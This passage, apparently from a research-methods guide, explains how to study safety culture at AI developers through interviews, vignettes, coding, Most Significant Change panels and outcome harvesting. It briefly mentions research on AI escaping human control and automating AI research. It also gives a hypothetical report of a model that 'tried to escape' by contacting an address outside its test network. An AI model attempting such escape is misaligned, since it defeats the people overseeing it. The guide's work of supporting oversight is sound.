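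A hypothetical case lets the speaker describe how the company works without confessing anything or exposing a colleague, and with less need to look good. Because everyone responds to the same case, the answers are easy to compare. The interviewer should ask what the engineer would do, since a speaker asked what she should do will probably give the company's written policy. To study change, the interviewer can then ask what would have happened if the engineer had noticed the same thing before the first of the six releases.

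Researchers sometimes change one detail of a story to see whether it affects people's answers. For example, half of the participants might hear that a vice-president has already announced the release date. With 30 interviews, this is useful only for starting a conversation. If 10 of the 15 people who hear the original story expect the engineer to speak up, and only 6 of the 15 who hear about the announcement do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time.

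Answers to vignettes are evidence of what people expect, and those expectations may come from rumours. They still matter, because an engineer who believes objecting is useless may stay silent even if the belief is false. In the example study, the researcher reports expectations separately from real events and examines any disagreement between the two. If nearly everyone says the invented engineer would speak up, but several people kept similar doubts to themselves, the researcher should ask those people how their own situation differed.

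### A question guide for the example study

Before the first question, the interviewer reads out the study's definition of an objection so that everyone knows informal remarks count. The guide has ten questions.

1. Here are the dates of the six releases. Which of them did you work on, and what was your job at the time?
2. Tell me about the last time someone wanted to delay or change a release for safety reasons.
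3. Tell me about the earliest time you remember, among these six releases, when someone wanted to do that.
4. Tell me about the last time the company gave something up for safety. Who made the decision?
5. Did you raise a doubt about any of the six releases? Whom did you tell, and what did they do?
6. Did you have a doubt about any of the six releases that you did not raise?
7. Do you know of any test results that were missing from a release file?
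8. (The vignette about the engineer and the outdated test.) What does she do, and what happens next?
9. Compare the first release you saw here with the latest. What is different about how people handle doubts, and what is the same?
10. What would a colleague who sees this differently tell me?

In questions 2 to 4, the interviewer asks for incidents and follows up on each by asking who did what, what people knew, what happened next and how the speaker knows. The interviewer reads questions 5 to 7 to everyone exactly as written, because the researcher will count the answers. Question 6 has the same wording as on the short form for people who decline an interview, so the researcher can combine the two sets of answers. If someone answers yes to question 6, the interviewer then asks, "What did you think would happen if you raised it?" and "What would have made it easier?"

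The interviewer asks about other people's objections before asking about times the interviewee stayed silent, which are harder to admit. The general question about change comes near the end because someone who has said that things are getting worse may then choose incidents that support that view. Newcomers answer only about the releases they saw.

An hour is a short time to cover all this. Butterfield and colleagues' first interviews averaged two and a half hours, far longer than most staff at an AI developer are likely to spare. An interviewer who is running late should drop the vignette and keep the three questions whose answers the researcher will count.

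The exact wording matters most when the subject is sensitive, as the following examples show.

| Weak question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is safety taken seriously here?" | Almost anyone can say yes without thinking of a single event | "Tell me about the last time someone wanted to delay a release." |
| "Has management become less willing to listen to objections?" | It suggests an answer, and "management" could mean anyone | "Who answered the objection to this release, and what did they say?" The interviewer then asks the same about an earlier release |
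| "Why didn't you speak up about the failed test?" | It assumes that the speaker knew and stayed silent, and sounds like an accusation | "When did you first hear about that result, and what did you do next?" |

The DNV interviews illustrate the first problem. Participants in both countries that Bach and colleagues studied generally described cybersecurity as a priority. Yet few employees knew what the company's cybersecurity policies said or where to find them, and it was often unclear what happened after someone reported a concern. A researcher who had asked only about priorities would have missed these weaknesses.

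### Choosing the interviewer

An interviewer from inside the company knows which meetings matter and what the code names mean. But staff may be less candid with someone who could become their manager. DNV's study was internal, and none of the contractors it invited to interviews responded, although contractors had supplied 97 of the 174 survey responses in one country. They may have had no paid time to take part, or they may not have wanted to discuss security lapses with their client in an interview, which, unlike the survey, could not be anonymous.

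An outsider is better placed to hear complaints about the company, but needs enough technical knowledge to follow them. If an engineer says "we ran the usual tests", an interviewer who doesn't know the field may not realise they should ask which tests, while an expert may assume they already know. The ideal interviewer understands the work but still asks, and recognises when an answer is approaching a trade secret in time to change the subject.

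Participants also guess whose side the interviewer is on. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers as part of a programme that trains people in AI safety. The introduction to each interview named Krueger as the supervisor, and he had already told McLean on the record how AI might escape human control. Some participants may have stressed the dangers to be agreeable, or played them down because they expected exaggeration. Every interview had the same introduction, so Field, Douglas and Krueger could not measure this effect. In the example study, the interviewer does not reveal an opinion of the company.

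A recording preserves the exact words of an interview, including any "we" that the interviewer failed to question, and lets a second person check the analysis. But an employer or a court could demand the recording. Only one of the 30 people interviewed at DNV refused to be recorded, but the interviews were about phishing emails and passwords rather than managers' decisions to release a model. When someone at an AI developer refuses, the interviewer should take notes, read the important sentences back to them before leaving, and write everything up the same day.

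Tools other than transcription software can pass material to an employer. Field and colleagues recorded their interviews on Google's video service and gave anonymised transcripts to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their participants included people from both companies, though there is no sign that either company looked at the material.

**One interviewer or two.** DNV usually sent an interviewer and a scribe, which let one of them concentrate on listening. But two outsiders facing one nervous employee can feel like a disciplinary hearing, and she has to trust one more person. As an alternative, Butterfield and colleagues have an expert listen to every third or fourth recording for leading questions and give feedback before the next interview. The example study uses one interviewer and has a colleague do this check before the recordings are deleted, so the consent terms have to mention that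 colleague.

Some researchers now use AI systems to conduct interviews. These systems don't tire, and interviewees don't have to confess anything to another person. *MimiTalk* (2025) claims that its system is good at eliciting candid expression, based partly on a comparison in which ten researchers conducted both human and AI interviews. The paper also reports limits in how the system handles cultural and emotional subtleties. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) is more cautious. It distinguishes the finding that participants accept such interviews from the untested claim that they give richer answers. Employees of an AI developer would also want to know whose model the interviewing system runs on.

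### Coding the transcripts

The researcher next attaches short labels, or codes, to passages in the transcripts. Codes in the example study might include "doubt raised", "doubt withheld" and "release changed". Some come from the research question, and others, such as "private chat group", emerge as the researcher reads.

Each claim in a passage also needs a label for how the speaker knows it. An engineer might say, "I told my manager that the results worried me, she took it to the vice-president, and he laughed, because nobody up there will ever move a date." The engineer knows first-hand what she told her manager. Her account of the manager's exchange with the vice-president is hearsay, unless she was in the room. Her explanation for why he laughed is opinion. A researcher who codes the whole sentence as "objection dismissed" treats all three as equally well established.

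Counting events is safer than counting mentions. The researcher keeps one entry for each objection and lists under it everyone who described it and how each person knows about it. An objection that six people describe then counts once, and the researcher can see whether any of them witnessed it.

Suppose the early transcripts support the guess that staff regard release dates as fixed. The researcher searches the rest for contrary cases, in which a date moved, and finds three. Hardware failures caused two of the delays, and a vice-president's safety objection caused the third. The explanation now needs revising. Dates can move, but perhaps an objection moves them only when it comes from someone near the top. The researcher can test this in the next interviews.

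### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people might code the same interview passage differently. At DNV, the interviewers and scribes coded the answers together and settled disagreements by discussion, so readers can't tell how often they disagreed or whether the most senior person usually won. If two people code the passages separately before discussing them, the researcher can report how often they initially agreed.

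Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each describes a withheld doubt. The first says yes to 30 passages and the second to 35, and they give the same answer on 85 of the 100.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Agreement of 85% sounds impressive, but the coders would often have agreed by luck. If they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said yes to 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5% of the passages and no to 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5%. The expected agreement is therefore 56%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

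*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but the boundaries are arbitrary. The disagreements are often more useful than the number. Here the second coder marked ten passages that the first did not. If most of them are remarks such as "I wasn't thrilled about it", the coders need to decide whether mild unease counts as a doubt, write the rule down, and code a fresh batch.

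Simple percentage agreement between coders is most misleading for rare events. Butterfield and colleagues pass on a guideline that an independent judge should place at least 80% of incidents in the same categories as the researcher. If two coders each flag five of 100 passages as reporting a suppressed test, but have no flagged passages in common, they still easily meet that standard because they agree on the 90 passages that neither flagged. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative, at about −0.05.

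High agreement between coders doesn't make their interpretation correct, because coders who share an assumption can make the same mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the speakers told the truth.

### Recent interview studies of AI practitioners

The study by Field and colleagues is one of the most relevant, because seven of its 25 participants worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. The researchers asked participants what they thought about AI systems that automate AI research. They found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal networks and referrals. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions with free follow-ups. Participants could skip questions and review their quotations.

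Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on what the other 157 think. They acknowledge that their sample was not random and do not claim a consensus among AI researchers. They say they wanted to find out the reasons behind people's views, and a varied sample of 25 can serve that purpose.

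They also acknowledge that one person developed the codes, so they did not measure agreement between coders. For the charts, Claude sorted the participants' positions and could answer "unsure". The results suggest a second coder would have been worthwhile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. In the main text, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected this, and others said it would depend on the company. The two figures may rest on different definitions, and a written rule for each category would have shown readers which definitions were used.

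All the participants from leading companies described regular internal discussions about AI that improves itself and said these were encouraged. One said he was impressed by how openly the leaders talked about worries about it. These answers are useful evidence of what people at those companies feel able to discuss. But the interviewers asked whether colleagues talked regularly about the subject and whether they were worried or excited, which invited general impressions. To learn about safety practice, they could have asked participants to describe the last such discussion, including who started it and whether anyone did anything differently afterwards.

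Participants generally reported that their colleagues held similar views. Field and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers reflect the positions of whole institutions. That inference is risky because a volunteer's account of colleagues' opinions is hearsay, and people often talk most to those who agree with them.

Other studies involve people further from the decision to release a model. Several participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* were students. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) drew its ten interviewees from practitioners who had already answered its survey, so they had volunteered twice. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues studied people who build software on models trained by others. The researchers interviewed 16 of these developers for about an hour each, surveyed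 86 practitioners, and compared the concerns they heard with 874 reported incidents.

The developers Gao and colleagues studied were generally well aware of how AI could fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. An interviewer who had asked only what worried them would have been much more reassured.

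## Collecting and selecting stories of change

The interviews produce dozens of incidents, with no obvious way to decide which matter most. In Most Significant Change (MSC), panels make that decision. People tell stories about something that changed, and a panel reads them, chooses the most significant and writes down its reasons. These reasons are useful for studying safety culture because they reveal a good deal about what the panel values. But the panel also sets aside most of what people said, so the method can easily make a company look better than it is.

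### How the method began

In 1994 Rick Davies, a doctoral student, needed a way to monitor a rural development programme in Bangladesh. The local charity that ran it had almost 550 staff (Davies, 1998, *An evolutionary approach to facilitating organisational learning*). Such programmes usually track indicators, quantities chosen in advance, such as the number of loans repaid. But according to BetterEvaluation's *Most significant change*, the people involved disagreed too much about what to count.

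Davies asked for stories instead. Each of four project offices chose one story in each of four areas and sent them to headquarters, where staff chose again from the 16. The headquarters staff then told the offices which stories they had chosen and why. According to a summary by Participatory Methods, the programme's members and its donors also took part.

Davies based the design on a theory of learning as evolution, in which an organisation selects from varied accounts those that best fit its values at the time. A story can therefore be selected because it describes something important, or because headquarters likes hearing it.

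Jess Dart later adapted the method for Target 10, a programme for dairy farmers in the Australian state of Victoria, and completed a doctorate on it in 2000. The standard guide is *The 'Most Significant Change' (MSC) Technique* (Davies and Dart, 2005). It lists 29 known uses up to 2004, mostly in development aid, with a few in farming and schools.

### The ten steps

Davies and Dart describe ten steps but consider only three of them essential.

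| Step | What people do | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise interest | Explain the method and try it on a small scale | No |
| 2. Define domains | Agree on broad kinds of change to look for | No |
| 3. Set the period | Decide how often to collect stories | No |
| 4. Collect stories | Ask people for the most significant change they saw | Yes |
| 5. Select stories | Read, discuss and choose in panels, and record the reasons | Yes |
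| 6. Feed back | Tell the storytellers what the panels chose and why | Yes |
| 7. Verify | Check the chosen stories | No |
| 8. Quantify | Add numbers, or ask how often the same thing happened elsewhere | No |
| 9. Analyse the full set | Study all the stories, including those the panels passed over | No |
| 10. Revise | Change the procedure in the light of experience | No |

Iriss' *Most Significant Change (MSC)* (2025) reduces the list to gathering stories, learning from them and feeding back the lessons. Many users copy the Bangladeshi arrangement, in which each level of management selects stories and passes them up to the next, but Davies told a reader of his website, MandE News, that this is optional and best suited to large numbers of stories.

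A study of safety culture also needs step 7, verifying the stories, because the panels could otherwise select a vivid but false one. It needs step 9, analysing the full set, so that readers learn what the panels rejected.

Feedback needs more caution than the guide suggests. Its main purpose is to encourage people to look for more of the kinds of change that the organisation values. That suits a charity trying to improve its work, but it can create a false trend in a study that tries to measure change. If all the winning stories in the first round describe improvements, staff learn what kind of story wins and may bring more of them to the second round, even if nothing at the company has changed. The example study therefore collects all its stories before announcing any selections.

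### The question and the story record

In Bangladesh, the core question asked for "the most significant change in the quality of people's lives" in the community over the last month. Fieldworkers wrote down stories they had heard unprompted during their work and held no special interviews. Davies and Dart explain that the question specifies a period, a place and a kind of change. It also asks for the speaker's own judgement, limits the answer to one thing, and requires a change rather than a description of how things are.

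Interviewers in the example study can ask, "Looking back over the six releases, what do you think was the most significant change, for better or worse, in how people here handle safety objections before a release?" The words "for better or worse" are an addition. The question fits after question 9, about what differs between the first release and the latest.

A story record has three parts: who collected the story and when the events happened; what happened; and why the storyteller considers it significant. Most stories fill a page or less.

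A record from the Jaman district of Ghana, reproduced in the guide, shows why the last two parts should be separate. In June 2001 the district's coordinating director complained to his senior staff that new members of the local assembly were demanding documents, including a draft audit report. The staff concluded that the members were entitled to such documents but should wait for the final version of the audit. The director accepted this with misgivings. In the explanation, the writer adds that assembly members had previously almost had to beg for documents. The writer therefore saw the demands as progress, while the director saw them as undue pressure. A reader given both the events and the interpretation can disagree with either man.

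### Domains for the example study

A domain is a broad category of change. Davies and Dart recommend three to five, and keep them vague so that people can decide for themselves what belongs in each. The example study uses five. Its main question concerns objections, but changes in incident reporting or resources could help explain why people object more or less often.

Suppose the 39 people who give full interviews provide 60 accounts, 48 of a change and 12 of no change.

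| Domain | What belongs in it | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Objections before release | A better way of raising or answering doubts | 12 |
| Incident reporting | A better way of reporting failures and learning from them | 10 |
| Resources for safety work | More staff, time or computing power for safety | 8 |
| Changes for the worse | A deterioration in any of these areas | 18 |
| Nothing changed | Something that stayed the same although the speaker expected it to change | 12 |

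The name of the fourth domain can affect which stories people contribute. Target 10 called its category for negative stories "lessons learned", and the aid agency ADRA used "changes that reflect an area to improve" in Laos. Milder names probably make people more willing to contribute. But "lessons learned" implies that the problem has already been dealt with, so an engineer whose objection is still unanswered might reasonably think her story doesn't belong there.

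The fifth domain departs from the guide by accepting reports that nothing has changed. When people say this, Davies and Dart advise asking them to look for any change at all and then choose the largest. That advice can help an aid worker get past a lazy answer, but at an AI developer it could hide a finding. If the company announced a new reporting system after the third release, and an engineer has since filed two reports and received no reply to either, the lack of change is the most important thing she has to say. To avoid empty answers, the interviewer asks what the speaker expected to change and why.

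### One story and three panels

The following story is invented. It belongs to the domain of changes for the worse.

In a story titled "Come and see me", a speaker describes a change between the third and fourth releases: "Anyone with a doubt about a release used to write it in a shared channel, and the release lead would answer there. Before the fourth release he asked us to bring doubts to him in person, to keep the channel readable. I told him that two runs of a test gave different results. He said he would look into it. I don't know whether he did. I haven't seen a doubt in the channel since." The speaker explains why the change matters: "I used to find out what other people were worried about. Now I can't tell whether nobody is worried or whether they all tell him in person."

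Three panels of six people read all 60 accounts after the speakers have approved the wording and removed details that could identify them. The first panel is made up of current staff, drawn by lot from people who did not give interviews. The second is made up of former staff, and the third of outsiders, such as safety managers from airlines and hospitals.

Storytellers should not sit on the panels. In a Ghanaian project where they did, they had to either lobby for their own stories or back their colleagues' stories and let their own districts down, according to a project report quoted in the guide.

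Davies and Dart recommend that a panel read no more than ten stories in a domain and meet for no more than two hours. The example study has more than ten stories in three domains, so each panel meets twice. Members vote in secret, explain their votes, and vote again. They do not agree on criteria beforehand, because those would reflect what they already thought was important. Someone writes down the reasons before the panel moves on. In Myanmar, senior staff of the charity CARE became so absorbed in the stories that they recorded very little.

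Suppose the strongest alternative to "Come and see me" is a story about an engineer who objected to the second release. Management changed the release and moved her to another team a month later.

The staff panel chooses "Come and see me" by four votes to two. The majority writes, "Few of us will ever lodge a formal objection, but we all read the channel and learned from it." The minority writes, "No channel will help if objecting costs you your project." The former staff choose the other story because they remember hearing about the move and becoming more careful afterwards. The outsiders also choose it, because the move looks like retaliation.

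The researcher now has a new explanation for the silence before the later releases. Perhaps people voiced doubts where nobody else could see them. The researcher can test this in later interviews by asking who knew about colleagues' doubts before each release. The staff panel could have pointed out a weakness in the outsiders' choice. If engineers at this company change teams every few months, the move may have been routine.

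The recorded reasons are also written for an audience, so they are only espoused values. The researcher can learn more from them by comparing them with the choices. If a panel writes that it most admires a willingness to delay a release, yet passes over both stories in which somebody delayed one, it is worth asking its members why.

### What selection does to 48 stories

Suppose the study had no separate domain for changes for the worse. A panel receives all 48 stories of change together, 30 about improvement and 18 about deterioration, and selects four, all of which describe improvements.

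If the panel had drawn the four stories by lot, the chance of this result would have been

30/48 × 29/47 × 28/46 × 27/45 ≈ 0.14.

A lottery would therefore select only improvements about 14% of the time, so this result alone does not prove that the panel was biased. It is some evidence of bias, because a panel that always chose improvements would produce this result every time, which is about seven times as often as a lottery would. But the panel may have judged fairly, if the four improvements really were the most important events.

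Only half of the 60 accounts described an improvement in the company's safety practice. Twelve described no change, and more than a third of the stories of change described safety practice getting worse. Readers who see only the four winning stories would conclude that it was improving, because they don't know that the other stories exist.

Passing stories up through several panels compounds the distortion, which can become large even if no single panel is very biased. Suppose the panels start with 18 stories of deterioration and 30 of improvement, and each panel is half as likely to keep a story of deterioration as a story of improvement. Each panel then halves the ratio of deterioration to improvement stories, so after three panels it falls from 0.6 to 0.075, and deterioration makes up about 7% of the remaining stories instead of 38%.

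A separate domain for deterioration ensures that at least one such story is selected. But if one story is selected from each of the five domains, the study's design fixes the published set at three improvements, one deterioration and one account of no change, whether the company is becoming safer or more reckless.

The report should therefore publish the number of accounts in each domain, how many people told them, how many separate events they describe, and which accounts each panel chose. Water for Women's *Theory-Based Most Significant Change* similarly separates the data into three sets: all the stories, the selected stories and the reasons for selection. Davies and Dart also recommend keeping the rejected stories and counting whose stories are selected, though they regard this as optional.

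Such counts have shown which stories panels prefer. Dart found that Target 10's panels were more likely to select stories told by farmers themselves, and stories about final results rather than activities. In Bangladesh, Davies tested whether headquarters staff favoured particular offices or colleagues and found no sign that they did. However, the stories chosen at the annual meeting with donors were about changes that had taken a long time. If panels at an AI developer had a similar preference, they would be less likely to select a story about something that went wrong last week.

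Reading the stories together can also reveal a pattern that no single story shows. Davies and Dart mention stories about people who overcame trouble repaying loans. Each was a success, but the steady flow of such stories suggested that more people were getting into trouble. Similarly, if ten engineers each describe catching a serious fault the night before a release, their stories together suggest that earlier tests are missing too much.

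These are counts of accounts, not estimates of the share of staff who hold a view. The example study estimates that share from the fixed questions everyone is asked.

### When managers sit on the panel

The guide says a panel should include, at a minimum, the line managers of those who sent in the stories. This makes sense in a charity, since managers can act on what they read, but in the example study it would give the story about the shared channel to the release lead or his superior.

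Even before the panel meets, an engineer who knows that her manager will read her story may choose one that is safer to tell. The panel then can't select the story she left out, whatever voting procedure it uses.

A senior panel member can sway the vote. Suppose four of six members prefer a story of deterioration, but the most senior member speaks first and praises a story about the new reporting system. Two of the four change their minds, and the panel chooses the story of improvement by four votes to two. A secret vote before the discussion would have recorded the original majority. NHS England's *Most significant change*, a short guide for health service teams, suggests private voting where people are afraid of seeming to criticise colleagues' work. The researcher should publish the totals from the votes before and after the discussion, because a large shift towards the senior member's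 choice is evidence about how people there handle disagreement.

A panel of managers may also reject true stories. Davies and Dart treat the panel as a first check on the facts, because well-informed members will not select a story that seems implausible or wrong. But a manager who had never heard of a suppressed test would probably find a true story about it implausible.

There are still good reasons to involve managers. They may know reasons for a decision that the storyteller couldn't see, and they control the budgets and schedules that a story may show to be inadequate. A CARE adviser in Myanmar reported that senior staff were fascinated by the stories because they rarely heard such things.

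The example study therefore gives managers a separate panel. It meets after the other three panels have recorded their choices, and it reads only stories whose tellers have agreed to let managers see them. In Bangladesh, donors and the programme's beneficiaries once judged the same stories in separate panels and then exchanged their choices. The table shows what each panel in the example study can contribute and how its choices might be biased.

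| Panel | What its members know | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Which events are ordinary and which are exceptional | Towards changes in their own daily work, and away from stories that embarrass colleagues |
| Former staff | The earlier releases, and what happened to people who objected | Towards stories that match their reasons for leaving |
| Outsiders | How other industries handle similar problems | Towards dramatic stories, some of which may have innocent explanations |
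| Managers | The reasons for decisions, and what the company could change | Towards improvements that they introduced |

If all four panels choose the same story, none of these leanings easily explains the choice. If the panels disagree, the report should print each choice with the reasons for it and not merge them.

### Criticisms and replies

MSC tends to collect success stories. About 90% of the stories in Target 10 were positive, as were 80 to 90% of those in Laos. Davies and Dart reply that knowing what a programme does at its best helps it do more of the same, and that users can add a domain for negative stories. The first reply is reasonable for advice to dairy farmers but much weaker for safety, where one ignored warning can outweigh nine that people handled well. If 90% of an AI developer's stories were positive, its management would probably be pleased, but other uses of the method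 have produced similar results.

A second worry is that panels will favour good storytellers. TASO's *Most Significant Change*, a summary from a British education research centre, warns that they may keep less articulate people from being heard. Davies and Dart, who promote the method, have seen panels notice this and adjust for it, and their impression is that quality of writing is rarely the main reason for a choice. But a panel would find it hard to know how much good storytelling had influenced its choice. At an AI developer, members of the safety teams may have an advantage because they discuss these subjects every day. The example study reduces this advantage by having the interviewer ask everyone the same follow-up questions and write up every story in the same form, while keeping the speaker's own words.

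TASO also points out that majority votes may silence unpopular views. Davies and Dart accept that this is a problem. Their remedies include recording dissent, letting an evenly divided panel choose two stories, and running separate panels for different groups.

The method asks for the most significant change, so it collects extreme cases rather than typical ones, and BetterEvaluation notes that the extremes are usually positive. Davies and Dart defend this as purposive sampling and argue that unusual cases can teach more than averages. They add that after a year in Bangladesh, more than 70% of the village groups in the pilot area had been the subject of at least one story, while a typical survey would have reached perhaps 10%. But a group can appear in the collection because of the one good thing that happened there, so wide coverage doesn't make the stories typical.

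Dart found a better way to choose where to collect stories when she evaluated a programme in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea. She had its projects sorted into grades such as very good and not so good, drew some at random from each grade, and had staff collect stories from those. The example study could pick two of the six releases at random and ask everyone who worked on them for the most significant event in how people handled doubts. Some of the answers would be dull, as can be expected from accounts of an ordinary release.

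Stories are also weak evidence of cause. The engineer's story implies that people stopped posting in the channel because they were asked to bring doubts in person. But the later releases may have been small updates that worried nobody, or people may have moved to a private chat group months earlier. TASO recommends using MSC before or alongside more rigorous methods, such as process tracing, in which the researcher works out what evidence each explanation would have left and then looks for it. If the request was the cause, messages should drop sharply after its date and the release lead should remember private conversations. BetterEvaluation considers MSC insufficient on its own for judging a programme's impact, and the guide also advises against using it alone.

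The guide's verification method checks too few stories for a study that publishes counts. Davies and Dart recommend checking the selected stories for invention, misunderstanding and exaggeration, and advise against random checks. This saves effort for a charity that acts only on the selected stories. But if the example study reports that 18 accounts describe deterioration, readers need to know whether the unselected ones are accurate too. The researcher should check all the selected stories and a random ten of the rest. If three of those ten contain serious errors, the totals deserve much less confidence. The guide sensibly advises calling these checks "exploration", since people who feel distrusted may report only what they think others expect.

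Finally, the method takes a lot of time. Juliet Willetts's evaluation of the pilot in Laos recorded 336 person-days over nine months in three offices, much of it for training. The four panels in the example study would need about 100 person-hours of meetings, plus reading time. Willetts and Crawford observe in *The most significant lessons about the Most Significant Change technique* that detailed critiques of the method are scarce and that most of the literature has never been formally published. Much of the evidence for the method's strengths therefore comes from people who chose to use it.

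### Whether anyone has used it inside an AI developer

Nobody appears to have published an account of using Most Significant Change inside an AI developer, although a company could have tried the method privately. The applications described in the guide and the later summaries all took place elsewhere. Palisade Research's video testimonials are stories, but they were not selected through a procedure like this one.

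The closest case may be a European project on gender equality in seven research institutions, which TASO describes. After four years, evaluators collected stories from beneficiaries, from the 20 "change agents" who had worked to bring about the changes, and from others. They sorted the stories into changes in individuals and changes in the institutions' culture, policies and structures. The project shows that the method can work among researchers and detect changes in how an institution operates. But these institutions had joined a project to change themselves, and the change agents had a reason to report success.

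The method would be harder to use inside an AI developer. Davies and Dart list a culture in which people can discuss failures as well as successes among the conditions that help it succeed, and a study of safety culture is meant to find out whether the company has such a culture. Employees will probably tell cheerful stories both at a company that lacks it and at one where things are going well. This is another reason to collect the stories in confidential interviews run by outsiders, rather than in the staff meetings that many users of the method prefer.

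### Outcome harvesting

Outcome harvesting is a related method that Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues developed for evaluating programmes whose results nobody could predict. The evaluator collects outcomes, meaning observable changes in what a person, group or institution does, and works backwards to find out what contributed to them. Each description is a sentence or two on who changed what, when and where. People who did not report the change but know about it then confirm, correct or dispute the description.

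The engineer's story would become: "Before the fourth release, the release lead asked staff to bring safety doubts to him in person instead of posting them in the shared channel." A second statement would describe what led him to do so. Neither statement depends on how well the engineer tells a story, and no panel has to judge which changes matter more, so the evaluator can keep all 18 changes for the worse.

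But the harvested sentence leaves out what the engineer lost when the channel went quiet, which was her reason for telling the story. Confirming an outcome also means showing the claim to another insider, who may guess its source. And an unvoiced doubt is not an observable change, so the harvest would omit both the engineer who deleted her message and her reasons for deleting it. The example study can use harvested statements to build a dated list of changes in practice, and use the panels to learn which of those changes people inside and outside the company think are important.

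## Recognising and reducing self-presentation

Suppose an engineer tells an interviewer, "Every objection gets a fair hearing here." She may know this is false and want to protect her team. She may believe it because she prefers not to think about two objections that led to no action. Or she may be repeating a sentence from a company meeting without having considered whether it is true. The transcript would look the same in each case, but the interviewer would need a different follow-up question.

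### Impression management, self-deception and company language

In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus showed that questionnaires designed to detect flattering answers combined two tendencies: impression management, in which people knowingly adjust an answer for their audience, and self-deception, in which they sincerely hold too favourable a view of themselves. He found that people managed impressions more when they answered in public, while self-deception changed little. Anonymity may therefore make an engineer who is hiding something more candid, but it does little for one who has deceived herself, because she already reports what she believes.

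Rehearsed company language is harder to classify as self-presentation, because the speaker may have no private opinion to conceal. It is still good evidence of what the company wants its staff to say.

| What the speaker is doing | Signs in the transcript | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Managing an impression | Gives detail about others but turns vague about her own part; answers a different question; asks who will read this | Offer a written form, or ask what a colleague would have done |
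| Deceiving herself | Sums things up confidently, then describes incidents that contradict the summary, without any discomfort | Read back the summary and the incident, and ask how they fit together |
| Repeating company language | Uses the wording of a policy or speech, with no people or dates | Ask when it last happened |
| Exaggerating danger | Moves quickly from a small observation to a disaster; is more certain now than she was at the time | Ask what she saw, and what she did that day |

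Company language is the easiest of these to detect because different people repeat it. If 11 of 30 people say that "safety is everyone's responsibility", they probably got the phrase from the same place. People who describe the same habit in different words and with different examples are more likely to have seen it themselves.

The other signs are weaker. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An engineer can also be vague because she has forgotten, or because the detail would identify a friend. The example study therefore uses these signs to decide what to ask next, and never codes a passage as "dishonest".

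Some researchers measure people's tendency to present themselves well, then use that score to adjust their other answers. In 1983 Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared adjusted personality scores with ratings by people's spouses. The adjustment generally did not improve the agreement and often made it worse, possibly because some people who describe themselves favourably, for example as always polite, are describing themselves accurately.

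### Speakers who exaggerate danger

Self-presentation can also make a company look more dangerous than it is. A researcher who campaigns for regulation may turn "the model failed this test twice" into "the model was out of control". An engineer who resigned has to explain, partly to herself, why she gave up her unvested shares, so she may emphasise a near-disaster over a quarrel with her manager. People who stay may enjoy describing their model as terrifying because it makes their team seem remarkable.

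Such motives are difficult to establish even with hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could have withheld the model to promote itself, out of sincere caution, or for both reasons.

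A developer's warning about its own product can be accurate even if it also makes the product look impressive. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at exposing security weaknesses. In June the American government took the danger seriously enough to block Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners for a couple of weeks.

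If an engineer says that a model "tried to escape", the interviewer can ask what a colleague looking at the same screen would have seen. The answer may be that the model twice requested an address outside the test network, which another person can check. It also helps to ask what would have reassured the engineer at the time, because someone who was really weighing the risk can often answer.

Exaggeration and denial can cancel out in a total. At the invented developer, 240 of the 1,200 staff held back an objection. Suppose 40% of them deny it, leaving 144 who admit it, and 10% of the other 960, or 96 people, falsely claim to have held one back. A survey of everyone would find 240, the correct number, but two in five of those people would be explaining why they held back an objection when they hadn't.

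### Causes of self-censorship and the proposed remedies

Self-censorship is a form of self-presentation in which people leave things out or change them to avoid trouble. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Aidan Homewood and co-authors, divides the causes of self-censorship into psychological causes, such as fear of retaliation and a sense of futility, and organisational and legal causes.

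The organisational causes include a "code of silence", under which employees openly or tacitly agree not to discuss compliance problems. The legal causes include confidentiality agreements, the risk of negligence claims, and several American laws that may apply to developers, such as the Defense Production Act, export controls and consumer protection rules. A remark to a reviewer could therefore eventually interest a government agency.

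Separating the causes helps because a remedy for one may not affect another. Anonymity reduces fear, but it doesn't give people a reason to speak if they have agreed with their colleagues to keep quiet or expect nothing to change.

Homewood and his co-authors propose anonymous reporting systems or surveys, private interviews that staff can believe are anonymous, and strong whistleblower protections. They want managers to explain what the law and confidentiality agreements forbid and what staff should tell reviewers. Companies could also pay bonuses for compliance and penalise noncompliance.

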